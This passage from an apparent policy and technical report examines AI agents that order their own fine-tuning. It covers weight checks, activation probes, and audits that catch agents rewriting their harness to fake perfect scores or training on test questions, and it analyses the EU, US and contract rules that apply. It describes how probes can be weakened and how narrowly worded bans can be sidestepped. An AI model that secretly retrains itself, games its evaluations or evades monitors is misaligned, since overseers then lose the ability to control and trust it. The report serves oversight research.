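Here γ_C and γ_N are the nonnegative amounts of each reference in the mixture. If γ_C is 0.3 and γ_N is 0.9, the score s is 0.25. A higher score means the training more closely resembled training to comply with harmful requests.

In four tests, the check scored a randomly chosen harmful model higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still worked well when only 5% of the training examples were harmful. It failed on models with hidden triggers, scoring the harmful model higher just 23% of the time, and reached only 72% after Bao and colleagues added reference models of that kind. They tested only supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion weights.

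TRACE would suit a service like Tinker, because the provider holds the trained adapter even when no complete data file exists. The provider would need only a few reference models per base model, and could then check each customer's model without holding conversations with it. But TRACE detects only the kinds of training the provider has built references for, and a reference for "an agent improving itself" would be hard to define.

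General-purpose models can also inspect weights to some extent. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small models as plain text and, in 7 of 10 runs, picked out one that had been harmfully fine-tuned. None of the models tested could identify what the harmful model did, so a provider would have little to tell the customer. An auditor without access to weights or training data can instead compare how the base and tuned models answer the same prompts, as *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does. That method assumes the affected task is already on the auditor's list.

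A provider that sends flagged jobs to human reviewers should expect them to make mistakes too. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an auditing exercise in which the team classified only one of five models correctly.

### Monitoring a model in use

A provider that hosts the tuned model can keep checking it after release. It could use a separate model to screen each request and answer, but that adds cost, and the separate model may be unable to interpret what the tuned model has learned. Using the tuned model to judge its own requests is less trustworthy, because the customer chose the data used to tune it.

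Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, used a probe instead. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Theirs reads the activations at the last token of the input, in one layer of the model. In its usual form, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

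where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the request is harmful. The provider can reject requests above one threshold and send less certain cases for review.

Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on activations from several tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B, some harmless and some that customers could misuse through coded requests. Training across many tuned models matters because a provider can't build a new probe for every customer. The probe correctly classified between 96.8% and 100% of the coded requests, including requests in codes it had not seen in training. On harmless models trained for general questions, protein research and other subjects, its accuracy was at least 99.6%. A separate frontier model instructed to watch for codes correctly classified between 45.8% and 100%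 of the coded requests.

Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model already produces. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and signs of deception, often sooner and with less compute than classifiers that read text. A provider might therefore be able to monitor for some changes in a model's aims as well as for harmful requests, although detecting deception in research models falls far short of detecting it reliably in customers' models.

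Youstra and colleagues found the probe's high accuracy using only coded requests and one base model, and they did not test it against people trying to defeat it. Later researchers have shown that fine-tuning can teach a model to weaken a probe's signal. Even a very accurate probe can raise many false alarms when most requests are harmless. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, a customer-service model that handled 5,000 requests a day would set off five false alarms daily, and a provider with 1,000 such customers would get 5,000.

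Fine-tuning can also shift the probe's false positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) discusses evidence that a probe can still rank requests correctly after a model is updated, while a threshold set for 5% false positives no longer gives 5%. The shift was smaller for models already trained as assistants, the kind providers mostly sell for fine-tuning. A provider should still recheck the threshold on harmless requests for each tuned model, possibly during the safety evaluation.

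### When the weights leave the provider

Tinker, Together AI and Fireworks AI let customers download the tuned weights of at least some models. Once a customer runs the downloaded model elsewhere, the provider can no longer monitor its requests, answers or activations.

The last chance to check such a model is therefore just before the download. A provider could make customers wait for an audit, but it might have many adapters to audit, because customers on Tinker can save one at many points during training. If an agent repeated one of Cheong and colleagues' rounds and wanted all 750 adapters, the audits would cost $750 at $1 each, while the training would cost less than $10. It would make more sense to run a cheap check on the weights of every adapter a customer downloads, and fully audit only those that look unusual.

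After a download, only the operator can still monitor the model. The operator holds the weights, so it can run its own tests and probes. If the agent arranged the download and rented a machine without the operator's knowledge, nobody would be monitoring the model.

### What a test for self-commissioned training would look for

An agent that improves itself through fine-tuning might produce a series of models, each better than the last. A provider could look for this by giving every tuned model the same difficult tasks and comparing the scores. The auditing agent already questions the base model and the tuned model side by side, so it could compare their abilities as well as their refusals.

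A provider should compare each tuned model with the original, not just with the previous version. Suppose a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly and gains two points with each job. Two such scores can easily differ by two points by chance, so the provider couldn't tell whether any single gain was real. After ten jobs the model would score 80%, and the gain over the original would be obvious. This comparison requires keeping the scores, but Microsoft's safety evaluation keeps only a verdict.

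Repeated jobs that build on one another are easier to spot. OpenAI's job requests name the base model, so the company could trace a tuned model back through the earlier models it was built from. But self-improvement doesn't have to produce such a chain. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, all ten generations started from the original model, so job records would show ten jobs on the same base model. The provider could connect them only if it also knew which model had written each training file.

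Neither sign is suspicious by itself, since honest customers also want better models and often retrain several times. The signs would be more informative together, for instance if a model gained general ability over many jobs, wrote its own data each time, and replaced the model that had ordered the training. Even then, they would be a reason to contact the operator, not proof that the agent lacked permission.

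No published test appears to look for this pattern. *WaXup* (2026) trains a model to describe what a change in weights does. It mentions models modifying themselves or their successors as a risk for oversight but doesn't test for it.

The closest work, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), examines the code of agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the program around the model. Some rewrites only make the agent appear to perform better. In one example, two lines hidden in a larger change overwrite the agent's recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

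Wang and colleagues tested how well auditors find such edits by having GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits, one dishonest and one harmless, at the same place in real harness changes. As an auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the dishonest edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the harmless edits but found just 24.8% of the dishonest ones. When a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audited real runs of five self-improving systems, it flagged tampering in 18.3% to 84.6% of the rounds, depending on the system. Some of those flags may be false alarms, since Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits in the earlier test.

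This approach would transfer only partly to fine-tuning. An auditor can read a two-line change to a program and see what it does, but can't do the same with a change to billions of weights. The auditor could still read the scripts an agent used to write its data, test its models and choose the next job, if the operator kept them. These might show that the agent had trained on the test questions, as some agents did in PostTrainBench, or had started preparing another job that nobody requested.

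## What laws, contracts and proposed bans would require

Providers would have more reason to look for agents that commission their own training if a law or contract required them to. Two proposals by researchers would come close to banning such training. Current laws deal with related matters, mainly who must document a modified model and which foreign companies may rent computing power.

### Two proposed bans

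In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

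The ban covers what a system is able to do, so it is stricter than a ban on the act itself. The signatories want developers to show that their systems won't cross the line, so a developer couldn't simply wait for an agent to misbehave. However, the statement is not binding, and it urges governments to register only training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which a small fine-tuning job would almost certainly not reach. The World Economic Forum (2025) later discussed similar red lines, including unauthorised self-replication.

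In the second proposal, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to agents "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They sort AI systems into five levels. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the model chooses which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. They see no clear benefit in the fifth level and many foreseeable harms. They discuss code but not weights or training, so applying their argument to fine-tuning goes beyond what they argued.

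| Would the ban cover this? | Beijing statement | Ban on fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| A change bought as a service | Probably | Only if the agent writes and runs its own code to order it |
| An added adapter | Yes, if it improves the agent | Same test as above |
| A successor model | Yes, if it is about as able as the agent, or more so | Same test as above |
| A job that a person approved without reading | Probably not | Possibly, because approval doesn't affect the definition |

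### Applying the bans to a fine-tuning job

The Beijing statement doesn't specify who has to do the training. An agent that orders and pays for training has improved itself in the ordinary sense, as a homeowner who hires a builder has improved the house. The statement requires both assistance and approval. The provider's staff arguably give the assistance, but a company that sells a service to every account holder hasn't approved this particular job.

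On a strict reading, the word "assistance" would also make the statement forbid jobs that operators want and have agreed to. If an operator approves a job and software does everything else, it's unclear whether any person has assisted.

Under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, an agent's level depends on how it orders the fine-tuning. It stays at the fourth level if it uses a tool its developer supplied, but may be at the fifth if it writes a script to send the identical request. The provider can't tell the two apart, so only developers and operators could apply a rule based on this difference. The definition fits Tinker better, because the customer's program controls the training procedure there and an agent would normally write that program.

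A ban on agents editing "their own weights" would have a loophole for adapters, since LoRA leaves the original weights fixed. The Beijing statement avoids this loophole by referring to improvement instead of weights. But a job that weakened an agent's refusals and left its abilities unchanged would not obviously count as an improvement, even though an overseer would want to prevent it.

The clause on new systems covers successors but gives no method for comparing abilities. A small model might be better than the agent at function calling but worse at everything else. An agent running on an older closed model could also tune an open-weight model that was already more capable than the agent. It is debatable whether the agent would then have "created" a system of greater ability, because another developer did nearly all the work.

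Clicking an approval button counts as explicit approval even if the person hasn't looked at the data. The Beijing statement's separate red line on deception concerns systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators, so it wouldn't clearly cover an agent that gives its operator a misleading summary of a training file. Mitchell and colleagues come closer to the problem when they call for "meaningful human oversight" and warn that people trust a system too much if it's usually right. An operator who has approved fifty good fine-tuning jobs will probably skim the next one.

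### How broadly to word a ban

Broad wording is attractive because each narrower version would let an agent get much the same result another way. An agent forbidden to edit its weights can buy an adapter, and one forbidden to tune its own model can train a successor. Exempting small jobs wouldn't be safe either, because 10 examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Even "training" may be too narrow a term, because Qwen3-Coder-480B became much less cautious after reading notes from its own earlier work.

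One argument for narrow wording is that companies already automate a lot of retraining. Suppose a retailer retrains 40 small models every night, and a new law requires a person to spend ten minutes reviewing each job. The reviews would take nearly seven hours a day, most of it spent on files that barely differ from the previous day's. The reviewer would soon start approving jobs without reading the files, which the law was supposed to prevent. AI developers also use models to write code, produce training data and grade answers, so a ban on all AI involvement in improving AI would stop much of their current work.

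A European Commission spokesperson made a related argument about the Commission's own rules, telling The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that a small modification shouldn't unduly burden these businesses.

A workable ban would probably cover a broad range of training methods, but only jobs that an agent decided to run. It could apply to any job whose resulting model will take over an agent's work, regardless of which company does the computing or which model the job starts from. It could exempt jobs for which a person had already fixed the data source, base model and schedule. The retailer could then carry on as before, while the customer-service agent that decided by itself to retrain would need approval. Although a law can't ensure that a person reads a file, it could require the operator to compare the new model's refusals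 with the old one's before switching over, and an inspector could check whether that comparison exists.

### European rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The Act calls this party the model's provider, and "model provider" here has the same meaning. The model provider is not necessarily the company that sells the fine-tuning.

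Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

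Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. If the model stays the same, the weights cancel out:

C(job) / C(original) ≈ D(job) / D(original)

Here C is compute and D is the number of training tokens. Inkling's developer trained it on 45 trillion tokens, so a modification would have to use about 15 trillion to reach the threshold. The customer-service agent's job used 360,000 tokens, which would be about 42 million times too few if the job were run on Inkling. Even at the $0.44 per million tokens that Tinker charges for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 15 trillion tokens would cost $6.6 million.

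A customer who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, so the same job on a model with eight billion weights would take

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations

The lower fixed threshold is about two million times higher, so an agent retraining its model every hour would take more than two centuries to reach it.

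The compute test is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, says the guidelines require a case-by-case judgement, with a presumption of significant change above one third. On that reading, a regulator could argue that a tiny fine-tuning job had significantly changed a model's systemic risk by removing its safeguards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead says that modifiers become model providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. It also says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

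Below the threshold, responsibility probably stays with the original developer. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this from the guidelines' silence, with an exception for a customer who markets the modified model under its own name. For training through an API, the guidelines add that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. When a customer tunes GPT-4.1, OpenAI keeps the weights, so the Commission might treat the change as OpenAI's own. Under the Act, the tuned version would then be part of the same model, and OpenAI's continuing duty to assess systemic risk would extend to it. The Commission is less likely to treat a change as the original developer's when a customer has downloaded and tuned an open-weight model.

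An agent can't be a model provider, because the Act's definition covers only people and organisations. If an agent's job somehow exceeded the threshold, the agent's operator would have to document the modification, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. For a model with systemic risk, the operator would also have to notify the Commission and assess the risks. These duties are the same whether a person or an agent orders the job.

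The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

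### American rules on cloud customers

The US Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain AI training by foreigners. A public database of AI policies lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

Even if the proposed rule took effect, it might not cover most fine-tuning services. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the rule's definition of a cloud product, which requires that the customer be able to run software "that is not predefined". A company that rents out GPUs clearly meets this definition. A customer who only uploads a data file for OpenAI to train on doesn't seem to run any software on OpenAI's service. Microsoft's service is harder to classify because a customer can supply a Python program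 as the grader for a reinforcement fine-tuning job.

The narrower reporting duty would apply when a cloud company knew that a foreigner's transaction could result in "a large AI model" with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. It wouldn't cover a model that plans deliveries for a furniture shop. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.

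The proposal would also identify the account holder, but that would not show whether an agent was using the operator's key. The records could still help an investigator afterwards. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the digital-rights group CDT, lists what companies would have to keep on foreign customers, including payment details and the internet address and time of each access. Those logs might show that a job came from the machine running the agent. CDT objected to the amount of data and pointed out that companies would also need information from Americans to establish who was foreign.

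A congressional bill drafted in January 2026 would create a similar requirement by directing the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its purpose is to find out whether particular foreign entities are training models in American data centres.

A different rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts access to advanced chips in data centres outside the United States, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Suppliers of the chips now need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to a large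 amount of computing power.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the licensing threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" across one data centre or a linked group. By the usual calculation, an H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while the agents in PostTrainBench used one. The rule also requires suppliers to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect some to ask about their customers' customers. Those questions concern nationality and ownership, so an agent working for a company in an unrestricted country would give the same answers as its operator.

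State laws on frontier developers barely apply to a customer's fine-tuning. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. The customer-service agent's fine-tuning job would add almost nothing to that total.

### What contracts add

A provider can impose conditions without new legislation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 15 July, applies to the model weights the company makes available and to "any modified version". A tuned copy of Inkling therefore remains subject to the policy after the customer downloads it, even though the company can then no longer monitor or disable it.

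The policy has no clause on agents, self-modification or training a successor. An agent that tunes Inkling to plan deliveries better, without its operator's knowledge, would not breach any of its restrictions by doing so. Several of the general clauses could still matter:

- Customers must not try to remove a model's protective measures in order to do something the policy prohibits. The word "attempt" suggests a deliberate act, so an agent that weakened refusals by accident would probably not be in breach.
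- Customers must not use the model for automated decisions that affect a person's rights, including financial ones. A customer-service agent that decides disputed refunds by itself could fall under this, tuned or not.
- Customers who offer the model to the public must disclose its known material limitations or risks. An operator who tested a tuned model and found weaker refusals would have to tell users if the weakness was material. An operator who never tested it would have nothing "known" to disclose, which is an unfortunate incentive.

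The policy also makes customers responsible for the products and services they build with the model, and for other people's use of those products, so an operator would struggle to argue that someone else was responsible for its agent's conduct. If the agent acted through the operator's account, the provider could suspend that account regardless of the agent's instructions. The position is much less clear if an agent opens its own account, because an agent isn't a legal person and can't be bound by the terms it accepts, and the operator may never have seen them.

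Separate service terms also cover the use of Inkling through Tinker, but the model policy takes precedence if the two conflict over the use of the model. Thinking Machines Lab can change the policy at any time, and continued use counts as acceptance. The company could therefore require a person to approve any job ordered by an agent much sooner than a government could pass such a rule, but it would still have trouble telling which jobs agents had ordered.

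Developers of closed models commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models, though Thinking Machines Lab's policy contains no such ban. These bans restrict successors more than self-tuning, because an agent that tunes its own model through the model's developer isn't helping a competitor. An agent that runs on a closed model and writes data to train an open-weight one might breach the ban, depending on what counts as competition. A model that answers one shop's support queries hardly competes with a general-purpose assistant, but a coding model sold to other companies might. To enforce the ban, the developer would also have to discover that its model wrote the data.

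### Whether a closed model that customers can tune is still closed

Many proposals for regulating AI treat open-weight models as riskier than closed ones, because a developer can't control what people do with weights it has released. Henderson and colleagues argued in January 2024 that a fine-tuning API removes much of this difference in risk. A customer who never sees the weights can still change the model's behaviour, and their team had found it just as easy and cheap to remove a closed model's safeguards as an open one's. They advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, sharing information and reducing risks, rather than on whether the models are open or closed.

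The argument is strongest on whether a model will refuse a harmful request and weaker on what happens next. The provider of a closed model can screen the data, test the tuned model, monitor its use and switch it off, and these checks have improved since 2024. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this when a customer trains the model on a rented machine. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that protections existed but judged that none could guarantee safety, which is still true.

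Once OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, customers won't be able to alter its newest models through its own API, and those models will again differ sharply from open ones. The argument for treating closed models like open ones still applies to GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud, to Gemini and to the Claude models that Amazon lets customers tune. A legislator who applied it to all closed models would now be wrong about some of the most capable ones.

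The advice to concentrate on use is stronger than the comparison behind it. A customer or agent that can no longer tune a closed model may tune an open-weight one instead.
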